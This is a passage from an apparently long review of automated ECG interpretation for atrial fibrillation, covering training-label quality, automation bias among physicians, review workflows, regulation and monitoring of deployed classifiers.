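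They then retrained the network on two public collections with better-documented labels. Its PPV rose to 87% and its sensitivity fell to 77%, for an F1 score of 0.81. On ECGs held out from the two public collections, the same network scored 0.94. The hospitals and patients in the training data changed along with the labels, so the better labels may not be the reason for the improvement.

In a further step, Galanty and colleagues added 8,500 recordings from their own intensive care unit, with labels from the rhythm notes that nurses made every hour. They tested the result against two references:

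| F1 score for AF | Without nurses' labels | With nurses' labels |
|---|---|---|
| Tested against nurses' notes | 0.743 | 0.829 |
| Tested against the expert panel | 0.814 | 0.830 |

The gain was 0.086 when measured against the nurses' notes but only 0.016 when measured against the expert panel. The two tests used different recordings, so the numbers are not strictly comparable. Still, the most natural explanation is that the network had mainly become better at predicting what the nurses would write. Without the expert panel, the researchers could have mistaken that for a large gain in accuracy.

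### Low sensitivity in patients with cardiomyopathy

The worst recent result for AF comes from a Turkish hospital. In *Evaluation of artificial intelligence-based electrocardiogram analysis tools in patients with hypertrophic cardiomyopathy*, Babur Guler, Guler and colleagues (2026) tested a network on 681 patients with hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a condition in which the heart muscle is abnormally thick. The network takes ECG images as input and recognizes the same six diagnoses as CODE. Its specificity for AF was 99.8% and its PPV was 96.6%, but its sensitivity was only 28.3%.

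These percentages fit only one set of counts. The network labeled 29 patients as having AF, 28 of them correctly. The hospital's database recorded AF in 99 patients, so the network missed 71.

Many of the 71 may not have been in AF when the ECG was taken. The reference was the manual diagnosis in the clinical database, and the article's definition of an abnormal ECG includes AF that is "paroxysmal or persistent". A ten-second tracing cannot show that AF comes and goes, so the label "paroxysmal" has to come from the patient's history. If a patient with paroxysmal AF had a normal tracing that day, the network's correct reading would count as a miss.

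The article's counts don't settle the question. One table lists AF in 34 patients, or 24.8%, which is correct for a group of 137 but not for 681. If only 34 tracings in the whole group showed AF, the network found about 82% of them, but the 34 may come from a smaller subgroup.

There is also evidence that the network itself performed badly. It found only 6% of first-degree heart block, 17% of slow sinus rhythm and 27% of fast sinus rhythm. A history of paroxysmal AF can't explain those misses, although they could arise if some database entries described a different ECG. Working from images may have contributed, since a poor scan can obscure small waves. Thickened heart muscle also changes the shape of the ECG, so these tracings differ from most of the training ECGs.

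Babur Guler and colleagues sensibly conclude that such tools need testing in each group of patients before clinical use. But the 28% should not be quoted as the network's sensitivity for AF on an ECG until a cardiologist re-reads the 71 tracings, which would take about three hours.

### A reference from inside the heart

All the references so far depend on someone's reading of an ECG or on a patient's records. For some rhythms, an electrophysiology study is a better source. Physicians pass thin wires into the heart and record directly how the impulse travels.

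*Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiogram to distinguish cavotricuspid isthmus dependence* uses such recordings as the reference. The researchers trained a network on 231 patients to tell whether a patient's fast atrial rhythm was typical flutter, which circulates through a particular strip of tissue in the right atrium and can usually be cured by destroying part of that strip. They tested the network on 57 other patients and asked European electrophysiologists to read the same ECGs.

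The network was right in 49 of the 57 patients (86%). The typical expert was right in 79%, with a range from 70% to 84%, and so misread about one in five of these ECGs. The ECGs were difficult and came from patients who were already having an invasive study.

The network and the experts' consensus agreed on 38 of the 57 patients and were right every time. This is encouraging for relying on agreement between a person and a machine, but with only 38 cases, the error rate when they agree could still be as high as about 9%. They disagreed on the other 19, so exactly one had to be right; the network was right in 11 cases and the experts in eight.

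Without the invasive recordings, the researchers would probably have used the experts' consensus as the reference. The network would then have appeared to be right in 38 of 57 patients (67%) instead of 86%.

A similar test for AF is possible in patients whose pacemaker has a wire in the atrium, because the device records atrial activity directly. That recording could serve as the reference for an ECG taken at the same moment, and it would not depend on anyone seeing P waves. But many of these patients have paced beats, which cause misreadings of their own, so the results might not apply to people without a pacemaker.

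## What physician review catches and what it misses

A physician who checks an AF reading can usually see the software's suggestion. Swedish primary care doctors accepted 47% of the false AF and flutter calls, and hospital physicians in the 2004 study by Bogun and colleagues left 24% uncorrected. The same doctors might have misread the same tracings without the suggestion, so only an experiment can show how much it contributed to these errors.

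### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, researchers first described it in aviation. A doctor who sees "atrial fibrillation" printed above an irregular rhythm on an ECG may take the irregularity as confirmation and stop looking for P waves.

Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti (2003) gave internal medicine residents two equally difficult sets of ECGs. One group saw the software's suggestions on the first set only, and the other group saw them on the second set only. Each set therefore had readers with and without suggestions. Lindow and colleagues summarize the results:

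| Software's suggestion | Residents right without seeing it | Residents right after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 53% | 68% |
| Wrong | 57% | 48% |

A correct suggestion raised the residents' accuracy by 15 percentage points and a wrong one lowered it by 9, so the residents gained overall if the software was right more than 37.5% of the time. If the software is right on 900 of 1,000 tracings, these rates imply that the residents' total errors fall from 466 to 340, but their errors on the 100 tracings it misreads rise from 43 to 52. Most of the added errors are ones the residents share with the software.

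Primary care physicians showed the same pattern in an earlier experiment. Hillson, Connelly and Liu (1995), in *The Effects of Computer-assisted Electrocardiographic Interpretation on Physicians' Diagnostic Decisions*, gave 40 of them ten case descriptions with ECGs, and half also received the software's reports. Those with reports agreed more often with the patients' actual diagnoses and spent about 45 seconds on each ECG, compared with 60 for those without. The reports gave the wrong rhythm for two of the ECGs. Only about five of the physicians with reports (24%) corrected the first error, and about two (10%) corrected the second.

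In the largest of these experiments, reported in *The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals*, Novotny, Bond and colleagues had 30 junior hospital doctors in Brno read the same 100 ECGs three times, about four weeks apart. Half of the doctors were training in cardiology and half in other specialties, such as oncology. They read the ECGs once without suggestions, once with a single suggestion that was deliberately wrong for half of the ECGs, and once with a choice of four diagnoses. The cardiology trainees accepted 31% of the wrong suggestions and the others accepted 42%, a difference that could be due to chance. Both groups accepted nearly 90% of the right ones.

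### What an odds ratio of 32 means

Several of these studies report odds ratios, which are easy to misinterpret. The odds of an error are the share of readings that are wrong divided by the share that are right. In Tsai and colleagues' study, residents read tracings that the software had misread. Without the software's suggestion, they were wrong on 43%, so the odds were 43/57, or 0.75. With it, they were wrong on 52%, so the odds were 52/48, or 1.08. The odds ratio is 1.08 divided by 0.75, about 1.4.

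In *Primary Care Physicians' Interpretation of Smartwatch ECGs in Atrial Fibrillation*, a wrong reading by the watch multiplied the odds of misreading an AF tracing by 32. That looks like a completely different phenomenon, but much of the gap comes from the choice of comparison:

| Study | Comparison | Odds ratio for an error |
|---|---|---|
| Tsai and colleagues | Wrong suggestion with no suggestion | 1.4 |
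| Novotny and colleagues | Wrong suggestion with no suggestion | 1.4 |
| Novotny and colleagues | Wrong suggestion with right suggestion | 11 |
| Smartwatch study, sinus rhythm | Wrong watch reading with right one | 17 |
| Smartwatch study, AF | Wrong watch reading with right one | 32 |

The first two rows measure only the harm from wrong suggestions, and their results agree well. The other three also include the benefit of right suggestions.

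The same distinction probably explains why *Automation bias in medicine* (Bond, Novotny and colleagues, 2018) reports that a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by 43% among cardiology trainees and by 59% among the others. This is apparently a second analysis of the data from the Brno experiment, since the number of readings, the design and many of the authors match. An odds ratio of 1.4 is too small to produce such large drops, so the 43% and 59% probably compare tracings that had a wrong suggestion with tracings that had a right one.

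The smartwatch study used 40 recordings from hospital patients, 20 that the watch had read correctly and 20 that it had read wrongly. Each of the 196 physicians saw the recordings with the watch's reading attached, as if a 70-year-old man with palpitations had brought them in. They misread 26% of the AF tracings. Combined with the odds ratio of 32, and ignoring the study's adjustments for other features of the tracings, that implies errors on about 3% of AF tracings when the watch was right and 49% when it was wrong. An error was therefore about 17 times as likely when the watch was wrong. The odds ratio is larger because odds ratios exaggerate differences in likelihood whenever errors are common in one of the groups.

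Even the factor of 17 can't be attributed to automation bias alone. Nobody read the tracings without seeing the watch's reading, and a recording that the watch gets wrong may well be hard for a physician too. The statistical model adjusted for artifacts, pacing and some other features, but it can't remove every difference in difficulty. The planted errors in Brno avoid most of this problem.

Physicians' tendency to follow the reading probably carries over from single-lead to 12-lead ECGs, since the experiments with 12-lead ECGs also found it. Some causes of error probably carry over too. Premature beats multiplied the odds of misreading sinus rhythm by 5.9, and artifacts by 3.5.

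The error rates from watch ECGs should not be applied to routine ECGs. A routine ECG has 12 leads, so a physician who can't find P waves in one can look in another. Small P waves often show best in lead V1, on the chest. A watch records only one lead, and physicians did much worse when the QRS complex pointed downwards in it.

Experience offers only limited protection against errors. In the smartwatch study, years in practice made no clear difference, though frequent practice with single-lead ECGs roughly halved the odds of misreading AF. The clearest data on experience come from mammography. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists received suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced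 ones. The first ten suggestions were always right, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the rest.

All these experiments included far more errors than doctors would see in a clinic. The Brno doctors saw a wrong suggestion on half the tracings, while the Swedish software was wrong in about one in 14 of its AF diagnoses. Frequent errors may have made the participants more suspicious than doctors are in daily work, and the experiments would then understate the bias. But doctors with real patients have more reason to look carefully, so the experiments could also overstate it.

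### A right reading followed by the wrong treatment

A wrong suggestion can affect treatment even if the physician reads the ECG correctly. In *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making*, Southern and Arnsten (2009) gave residents a single ECG and a short case description. Residents who also saw an erroneous software reading interpreted the tracing no differently from the others, but 30% of them recommended revascularization, a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart muscle, compared with 10% of the others.

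The case concerned blocked coronary arteries, not AF, and one ECG is weak evidence, but the same thing could plausibly happen with AF. A doctor might write "probably sinus rhythm with premature beats" but still order a week of monitoring or start an anticoagulant because the computer's printout listed AF. The report and any training label taken from it would be correct, and the case would be counted as a success in a study that looked only at corrected reports.

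### Why the treating cardiologist may do better

Anh and colleagues (2006) found that cardiologists reading their own patients' ECGs corrected 94% of the software's errors, while overreading cardiologists corrected 72%.

The proposed reason is that the treating cardiologist knows the patient. Someone who remembers that a patient has had frequent premature beats for years will look for them before accepting AF. *Impact of automatic acquisition of key clinical information* offers some support for this in its introduction, which describes three cardiologists who read 52 ECGs without clinical information and again three weeks later with it. The history changed some of their readings.

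Other explanations fit just as well. A treating cardiologist has to act on the result, whereas an overreader may have a long queue and will never meet the patient. Treating cardiologists may also have older tracings to compare, or find out later that a reading was wrong. The two groups may also have faced different errors. For example, a false AF call is easier to reject in a patient with a known pacemaker than in an unfamiliar patient with hidden P waves.

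If knowledge of the patient explains the difference, a hospital could show overreaders each patient's history and previous ECG. If workload explains it, this extra information would help little, and the hospital should give overreaders fewer ECGs to read.

A cardiologist who knows that a patient has paroxysmal AF may be quicker to see AF in a doubtful tracing. That may be sensible for the patient, but the training label then partly reflects the medical history rather than the ten-second ECG.

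### Fewer edits at Cedars-Sinai

Experiments involve a few dozen readers and a few dozen tracings. The records of a large hospital show what physicians do with the software's reports in practice, but they are harder to interpret. Chiu and colleagues compared the software's first report with the physician's final one for 159,630 ECGs at Cedars-Sinai and found some change in the text of 31.3%. The fall from 42% to 18% was not steady:

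| Years | ECGs | Edited | Read by software version 22 | Read by version 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–12 | 49,185 | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| 2013–14 | 13,110 | 31% | 44% | 0% |
| 2015–16 | 9,600 | 48% | 88% | 0% |
| 2017–18 | 10,838 | 39% | 72% | 0% |
| 2019–20 | 11,973 | 22% | 65% | 14% |
| 2021–22 | 23,343 | 26% | 49% | 51% |
| 2023 | 41,572 | 18% | 2% | 98% |

Better software cannot explain the largest drop in the share of reports that physicians edited, from 48% in 2015–16 to 22% in 2019–20, because version 22 read most of the ECGs in both periods. Even if physicians had edited none of the version 23 reports in 2019–20, they would have edited only 25% of the rest. The last two rows are consistent with better software, since edits became rarer as version 23 replaced version 22.

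The edit rate could also fall because physicians come to trust the software more, whether or not it has improved. Physicians with under 15 years of experience edited 25% of reports, compared with 42% for those with 16 to 23 years. The less experienced physicians may accept more errors, or they may make fewer wording changes that don't affect the diagnosis.

A third possible explanation for the peak is the sampling. Eight physicians read most of the hospital's ECGs, so Chiu and colleagues took 10,000 from each, which made up half of the final sample. Only 9,600 ECGs in the sample come from 2015–16, fewer than the number taken from each of these physicians. If a physician who edited often read many of the ECGs from those years, that person's habits could explain much of the peak. Chiu and colleagues write that they could not account for staff turnover or changes in hospital practice.

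Experts could distinguish between the three explanations by re-reading a random sample of unedited reports from each period. Errors in these reports should have become rarer or stayed rare if the software has improved, and should have become more common if physicians have become more deferential.

The article's tables give no separate figure for AF. The closest figure is for a group of 12 abnormal rhythms, which physicians deleted from 28% of the reports that mentioned them. Physicians deleted such a rhythm 4,971 times and added one 6,589 times. A change from AF to flutter counts as one deletion and one addition, so the 28% is not an estimate of the share of AF calls that were false.

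### How much protection a check gives

One reason for physician review is that people and software make partly different errors. In *The impact of Computer-assisted Test Interpretation on Physician Decision Making* (Brailer, Kroch and Pauly, 1997), 22 cardiologists each read 80 ECGs, half of them with the software's interpretation. With it, they were 28% faster and came closer to an expert benchmark, without more false positives. Brailer and colleagues conclude that the best approach combines person and machine.

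A physician and a computer together are not always more accurate than the computer alone. *The impact of an ECG computer analysis program on the cardiologist's interpretation* (1983) tested nine readers on ECGs from 180 patients whose diagnoses were known from evidence other than the ECG. The readers were right in 54% of cases before they saw the computer's report and 62% afterwards. The computer was right in 76%, so they would have done better by accepting every report. This result should not be applied to AF, which physicians diagnose from the ECG itself, but it shows that reviewers also make mistakes by overruling a machine.

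The acceptance rates from Brno allow a rough estimate of both kinds of mistake. Suppose software reports AF on 100 ECGs and is right on 90 of them:

| Reviewer | Right calls kept | Right calls rejected | Wrong calls kept | Wrong calls rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiology trainees | 81 | 9 | 3 | 7 |
| Other trainees | 79 | 11 | 4 | 6 |

After physician review, 4% or 5% of the remaining AF calls are wrong, down from 10%. But the reviewers also reject 9 to 11 real cases of AF, so the total number of errors rises from 10 to 12 or 15. The physicians who overread the Veritas software did better and halved the number of errors.

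The balance is probably better in practice than in the table, because only 12 of the 100 Brno tracings showed AF or flutter, the doctors were junior, and frequent wrong suggestions gave them a reason to reject right ones. Still, a reviewer who catches 69% of the wrong calls, as the cardiology trainees did, reduces total errors only by rejecting fewer than 7.7% of the right ones. That limit falls as the software improves, reaching 1.4% when 98% of its AF calls are right.

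The total counts an unnecessary anticoagulant and an untreated stroke risk as equally bad, which they are not for the patient.

Physician review may give false assurance, mainly because of how others use the result. A confirmed report looks the same whether the physician searched every lead for P waves or glanced at the printout and signed. Other doctors and researchers may then count it as two independent opinions when the second is only partly independent of the first. The physician's confidence is also a poor guide to accuracy. In Brno, the two correlated only weakly, and even more weakly when the physician had seen a wrong suggestion.

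Newer classifiers could make this worse. Bittencourt (2025) argues in a cardiology editorial that people rely more heavily on systems they do not fully understand. A reviewer can compare the PR interval reported by a rule-based program with the tracing, but cannot check a bare AF probability in the same way.

### Reading first

The simplest remedy is to hide the AI's suggestion until the physician has recorded a reading. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues tested this order in *Who Goes First?* (2022) with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in X-rays of 40 dogs. One group saw the AI's output with the image, and the other had to record a provisional answer before seeing the output.

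Radiologists who gave a provisional answer before seeing the AI's output took no longer than those who saw it from the start. They rarely changed their answers and were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. Because the AI was more accurate than the radiologists in this study, those who saw its output from the start were slightly more accurate overall, even though they also adopted more of its errors.

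Whether it helps to read the ECG for AF before seeing the software's suggestion therefore depends on the reader. The English GPs, who read without suggestions, were wrong in most of their AF diagnoses, so sticking to their first answers would have kept many false diagnoses. Cardiologists have more to gain from reading first because they identify AF more accurately than the software does.

Having physicians read the ECG before seeing the software's interpretation would also make their disagreements with the software more useful for finding wrong labels, but only if the hospital stored both their first and final readings.

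There is less evidence from ECGs. In *Painting the black box white*, Cabitza, Cameli and colleagues (2022) compared the two orders among 44 cardiology residents and specialists. They write that the order significantly affected accuracy but give the figures elsewhere. The results in this paper concern the written explanations that accompanied each suggestion, 40% of which were wrong or irrelevant. Readers did not rate the wrong explanations significantly lower than the right ones, and those who rated the explanations highly changed their diagnoses more often. A written explanation of why a tracing shows AF might therefore make a wrong diagnosis more persuasive.

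### Showing doubt

Software could also show how certain it is. Knoery, Bond and colleagues (*SPICED-ACS*) tested a "certainty index" for heart attacks with 91 doctors, nurses and ambulance staff. Participants were right less often with an index (1,868 of 2,535 readings, 74%) than without one (574 of 727, 79%), although the paper concludes that the index improved accuracy.

The level of the index made a larger difference, with accuracy of about 81% when it was low, 75% when it was medium and 65% when it was high. Knoery and colleagues plausibly suggest that a low value makes readers look more carefully. However, the researchers had invented the values, and many contradicted the ECG. The experiment shows that an unwarranted "95% certain" may do harm, but it provides little evidence about an index whose stated certainty matches its accuracy.

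An index for AF would have to meet that standard on difficult tracings, such as those with frequent premature beats. A classifier trained on reports that mislabel most of these ECGs as AF would give high confidence to its false AF calls, and showing that confidence would mislead the reviewing physician further.

Listing several diagnoses is another way to show doubt. The Brno doctors did much better with four diagnoses to choose from than with none. But one of the four was always right, so part of the gain came from turning the task into a multiple-choice test. This round also always came last, which may also have affected the results. For AF, if a printout read "AF, or sinus rhythm with premature atrial beats", the doctor would at least know what to look for. None of these studies tested that wording.

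### A second reader before treatment

These display changes don't help a doctor who cannot recognize the rhythm. Every Swedish patient who starts an anticoagulant is already referred to an anticoagulation service, and Lindow and colleagues suggest that physicians there with strong ECG skills should give the tracing a second reading.

The region's software reported AF or flutter in 988 patients in six months. At 25 ECGs an hour, one expert could read an ECG from each patient in only about 40 hours. Checking only patients about to start treatment would take less time, since many of the 988 presumably had known AF. In the same period, 12 patients started an anticoagulant because of a false diagnosis. If the second reader corrected errors at the rates that Anh and colleagues found, one to three of the 12 would still have started the drug.

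That estimate may be too optimistic, because these tracings had already misled both the software and a doctor. In the nine Swedish cases where someone asked a cardiologist, the final diagnosis was right every time, but nine successes are compatible with a true success rate as low as about two thirds. The second reader should also record a rhythm before seeing the earlier readings, or the same bias could affect all three readings.

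A second reading before treatment catches only false diagnoses of AF. If the software reports a patient's AF as fast sinus rhythm and the doctor agrees, that patient never reaches the anticoagulation service. Finding such patients would require rereading selected ECGs that nobody has called AF, such as fast rhythms in older people, which would take far more than 40 hours.

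## When and by whom an automated reading must be checked

No service can afford to have several experts read every ECG. It has to decide which automated readings a physician checks, and whether the physician sees the machine's answer before or after looking at the tracing. Each common arrangement lets different errors through:

| Arrangement | What physicians read | When they see the machine's reading | AF errors that nobody notices |
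|---|---|---|---|
| Overreading | Every ECG | Before or during their own reading | Those the physician accepts |
| Machine as second reader | Every ECG, and disagreements twice | After their own reading | Those both make |
| Urgent cases first | Every ECG, in a different order | As a flag in the queue | Same as for overreading |
| Automatic release of normal ECGs | Only ECGs the machine does not call normal | Varies | AF that the machine calls normal |
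| Confirmation before treatment | AF calls that would lead to an anticoagulant | Ideally after their own reading | Missed AF |

Many clinics use rule-based software followed by overreading. *Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence* (Lobodzinski and Piotrowicz, 2026) describes this approach as efficient but inconsistent in accuracy.

### A cardiologist for every ECG

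The telehealth service in Minas Gerais reports on more than 8,000 ECGs a day from 14 Brazilian states, and a cardiologist reads every one. *CODE-II* describes the route:

1. A nursing technician at the clinic usually records two to four tracings of 7 to 12 seconds each, and asks about symptoms, medicines and known diseases.
2. The Glasgow program measures the tracings. The platform puts the exam in a queue according to the urgency the clinic gave it, its time of arrival and the ECG data.
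3. A cardiologist opens the tracings alongside the patient's answers and the measurements. Abnormal measurements appear in red and borderline ones in orange.
4. The cardiologist selects diagnoses from the fixed list, and the clinic downloads the report.

The extra tracings help with AF, because 30 seconds of rhythm show whether the beats follow a pattern better than ten seconds do.

About a quarter of the exams are urgent. In *Tele-Electrocardiography and Mortality*, Paixão, Soares and colleagues (2026) report a median reporting time of 47 seconds for emergencies and about 41 minutes for elective exams. They do not state when they start measuring. If they start when the ECG arrives, half of the emergency readings take less than 47 seconds. A physician can recognize typical AF in that time but can hardly search 12 leads for a hidden P wave.

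Reading 8,000 ECGs at 25 an hour takes 320 hours, or an eight-hour day for each of 40 cardiologists. The service has just over 40 cardiologists in total, so they presumably read faster than that.

A heavy workload may reduce the quality of readings. In the test set, the cardiologist who read nearly all of the 8,475 ECGs had an F1 score of 0.869 against the final labels, while the average among the 20 busiest reviewers was 0.966. The comparison is imperfect because the reviewers' own readings helped decide the labels, and those who read fewer ECGs saw fewer of the rare diagnoses.

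Using a classifier to move urgent cases up the queue carries little risk because a cardiologist still reads every ECG, so a mistake mostly means a longer wait. In a randomized study of patients with a major heart attack, AI triage of ECGs shortened the time from arrival to reopening the artery from 96 minutes to 82. Few patients with AF need treatment that quickly, so the benefit for them is probably smaller.

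The threshold for such a flag has to be low to miss few urgent cases, which produces many false alarms. For every 100 findings across the 66 diagnoses, the CODE-II network detected 80 and raised about 47 false alarms when thresholds were chosen for the best F1 score. With thresholds that gave more weight to sensitivity, it detected 95 and raised about 320 false alarms.

### The machine as second reader

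In one arrangement, the classifier's output stays hidden until a physician has read the ECG and recorded a diagnosis. If the classifier and the physician disagree about AF, another physician reads the ECG.

In the English screening trial by Mant and colleagues, GPs and software separately read the same 1,454 routine ECGs. The GPs made 134 errors and disagreed with the software on 138 ECGs, about one in ten. If an expert had re-read those 138 correctly, only the 11 errors that the GPs and software shared would have remained.

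Cardiologists would gain less because they make fewer errors. The gain also shrinks if physicians see the machine's reading first, because automation bias leads them to accept some errors they would otherwise have caught.

Reviewing disagreements about AF may add only modest work. If the cardiologist and the classifier disagreed about AF on 1% of the Minas Gerais ECGs, someone would have to re-read 80 a day, which would take about three hours. Reviewing disagreements on any of the 66 diagnoses would be far more work, since even the cardiologists who labeled the test set disagreed with one another on a quarter of the exams.

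### Releasing normal ECGs unread

Half of the ECGs in CODE-II are normal, so a service could save the most time by automating the reports for those. Researchers at the Minas Gerais service built a network for this purpose from more than 2.9 million ECGs. They then tested it on the live platform with 10,369 ECGs that cardiologists reported without seeing its output. The network's AUROC was 0.918, slightly below the 0.933 it had reached on older ECGs.

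If ECGs are to be released without review, the figure that matters is the positive predictive value (PPV), or precision, of a "normal" call, meaning the share of such calls that are correct. The researchers chose a strict score threshold of 0.968, which kept precision at 95% or more in the older data. The network calls an ECG normal only if its score is above this threshold.

A precision of 95% means that cardiologists consider one in 20 of the ECGs labeled "normal" to be abnormal. Suppose 4,000 of a day's 8,000 ECGs are normal and the network correctly labels 60% of them, a rate assumed here for illustration. It would release about 2,530 ECGs, about 130 of them abnormal, and save roughly 100 hours of reading.

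The important number is how many of those 130 would show AF, and it cannot be calculated from overall precision. About 150 of the day's ECGs show AF. If the network missed AF as often as other abnormalities, about five of the 130 would show AF. The real number may be much lower, because AF is easier to see than the most common abnormality in CODE-II, a nonspecific change in the waves after the QRS complex. A service could also send every ECG with irregular beats to a cardiologist, whatever the network's score. This would catch most AF, but not cases with a regular pulse.

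*CODE-II* presents automatic identification of normal tracings as a way to let specialists focus on the rest. The service's cardiologists still read every tracing.

ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Evaluation of Clinical Intelligence Support to Reduce Errors in Normal ECGs (PRECISE-ECG)* describes a planned randomized trial of the network as an assistant, with 710 patients in two groups. Specialists read one group's ECGs with the network's suggestion, "normal" or not, and the other group's without it. A panel of three specialists decides the correct answer. The main outcome is the share of the specialists' "normal" readings that are correct. The investigators also plan to measure reading time and to count the ECGs that specialists called normal despite major abnormalities, including AF.

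The investigators planned to enroll all participants within a few days in October 2025 and finish by November 1. In June 2026, a copy of the registry record on Syfrah (2025) still listed the trial as "not yet recruiting". But the investigators had last updated it in September 2025, before the planned start, so it does not show whether the trial went ahead. They do not appear to have published any results.

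Even if the trial clearly succeeded, it would not justify releasing ECGs without specialist review, because a specialist reads every ECG in both groups. The trial is also too small to settle the question for AF, since at the service's usual rate, 710 ECGs would include about 13 AF cases, split between the groups.

### Long recordings sent straight to physicians

The strongest evidence for letting a machine read ECGs alone comes from ambulatory ECGs, which patients wear for days or weeks. These recordings are too long for a physician to read in full, so a technician usually reviews them with software and sends the physician a report with selected episodes.

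Some services already leave the final reading to technicians. In the screening trial described in *Active Monitoring for AtriaL FIbrillation (AMALFI)*, iRhythm's neural network proposed findings and the company's technicians reviewed them. The study team in Oxford did not recheck the readings, and the protocol did not require another test to confirm AF, although patients' GPs could order one.

Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence for direct-to-physician reporting of ambulatory electrocardiography*, tested whether a classifier could replace technicians. They ran a model called DeepRhythmAI on recordings from 14,606 American patients, on average two weeks long, which 167 technicians had already analyzed in routine care. A program then picked 5,235 short strips on which the model, the technicians or both had marked a rhythm, and panels of three physicians read the strips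 without knowing who had marked what.

For AF lasting at least 30 seconds, the results were:

| Per 1,000 patients | Model | Technicians |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with AF found | 124 | 115 |
| Patients with AF missed | 1 | 12 |
| False AF findings | 27 | 14 |

The model had a higher sensitivity than the technicians (99.1% vs. 90.5%) but a lower PPV (82% vs. 89%). Across all serious rhythm disorders, it missed 3.2 diagnoses per 1,000 patients, while the technicians missed 44.3. It made 12 false findings per 1,000 days of recording, compared with five for the technicians.

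Replacing the technicians with the model would therefore have found AF in about ten more patients per 1,000, but also produced 12 or 13 more false AF findings for physicians to reject. That seems worthwhile if physicians do reject them, but the study compared the model with technicians and didn't measure what physicians did with the model's reports.

The 99.1% is also an upper limit, because Johnson and colleagues could count a missed case only if the other reader had found it. AF that both readers missed was therefore not counted against either. They acknowledge this and argue that the comparison still favors the model. The technicians worked between 2016 and 2019 with older software, and a newer program might have helped them more. Medicalgorithmics makes both the model and the recorder, and Lund University's announcement of the study includes a conflict-of-interest statement for Johnson.

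These results do not apply to a ten-second ECG. A reader of a two-week recording can miss many episodes of AF and still diagnose it from one, but the reader of a routine ECG has only one chance. The technicians probably did worse than the model because they had so much data to review. Across all the serious rhythm disorders, their risk of missing a diagnosis was about 8 times the model's in recordings of one or two days, and 18 times in those of eight days or more. A physician can look at an entire routine ECG in a minute or two, so a machine's ability to handle large volumes of data is no advantage there.

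The model's PPV would also be much lower in Minas Gerais, where one ECG in 53 shows AF, than among the monitored patients, about one in eight of whom had AF. However, the recorder had only two leads, while a classifier for routine ECGs can use 12.

### What the rules require

American and European law treat ECG analysis software as a medical device even if a physician checks every reading. The US 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software used only to advise physicians, but not software that analyzes a signal such as an ECG. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) classifies much of this software as programmable diagnostic computers, which are in class II (moderate risk). Makers usually obtain clearance by showing that their product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

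The requirement for a physician's check comes from the intended use, the maker's statement of what the software is for. For professional ECG software, it typically presents the reading as advice for a qualified person to review, not as a diagnosis by itself. The FDA's category for ECG apps sold directly to consumers also excludes diagnosis. But an intended use does not specify how carefully a physician must review the tracing, or whether the physician should read it before seeing the software's interpretation. To sell a classifier that releases normal ECGs without a physician reading them, a company would need an intended use that covers this and evidence to support it.

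In the European Union, Rule 11 of the Medical Device Regulation puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher, depending on how much harm a wrong decision could do. An independent body must assess such software before it goes on sale. An AI system that needs this assessment also counts as high-risk under the EU's AI Act.

Article 14 of the AI Act requires makers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard the output and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organization using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A hospital could meet these duties without having a physician read every ECG.

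The oversight duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (*The National Law Review*, 2026) reports that an amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

The European cardiology guideline by Van Gelder and colleagues recommends that a physician review the ECG to make a definite diagnosis of AF and start treatment. The 2023 American guideline recommends that a first diagnosis of AF be based on a clinician's visual reading of the signal, whatever device recorded it. By this standard, a clinician should read the tracing before accepting a classifier's AF result as a diagnosis.

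Neither guideline requires the reader to be a cardiologist or to look at the tracing before seeing the software's suggestion. The Swedish primary care doctors who looked at a tracing wrongly marked "atrial fibrillation" and agreed with the label would therefore have met the standard.

### Monitoring after installation

A classifier that did well in a trial can do worse later because patients, ECG machines and the software itself change. Physicians' routine corrections measure this decline poorly because they leave out every error that a physician accepted.

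*Opportunistic Screening of Wolff-Parkinson-White Syndrome using Single-Lead AI-ECG Mobile System* (2025) describes a better way to choose which results to check. The study covered more than 3.5 million recordings from a mobile ECG system in China that screened for an abnormal extra connection between the atria and the ventricles. Users could ask a cardiologist to review a result, but because they chose which results to send, the reviewed cases alone would have given a biased positive predictive value (PPV). The researchers therefore drew 500 positive results at random from those no cardiologist had reviewed, and three cardiologists read them independently. A result counted as correct only if all three agreed, which makes the PPV a cautious estimate.

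A hospital could do the same with its AF calls, but small changes take a lot of reading to detect. To show reliably that PPV has fallen from 90% to 85%, experts would have to re-read almost 700 AF calls from before the change and as many from after it, which would take one reader about 55 hours.

Results also have to be separated by software version. Physicians at Cedars-Sinai used two versions at the same time for several years, so a comparison by date would have mixed results from both. Each stored reading needs a version number, which would also have prevented the confusion over the Glasgow release used for CODE.

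Tracking each site separately is harder. The Minas Gerais service covers more than 1,400 municipalities and sees about 150 cases of AF a day, so an average municipality has one every nine days. Collecting enough AF calls to estimate a single clinic's error rate would take years. The service could group clinics by the model of their ECG machine, or track figures that don't require expert review, such as the share of ECGs called AF and the share too noisy to read. A sudden jump at one clinic might be due to a faulty cable or a new group of patients, and someone would have to look at the tracings to find out.

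Thresholds also need checking. In the CODE-II test, the network missed every case of three rare diagnoses at the thresholds set in advance, but found some of them at much lower thresholds. One of the three was multifocal atrial tachycardia, an irregular rhythm that has P waves of several shapes and that readers can mistake for AF.

### When accepted errors become labels

Many developers will want to retrain a classifier on the reports that physicians have checked since it was installed. If a physician accepted a false AF call, that ECG enters the new training set with an AF label that looks like a physician's independent reading.

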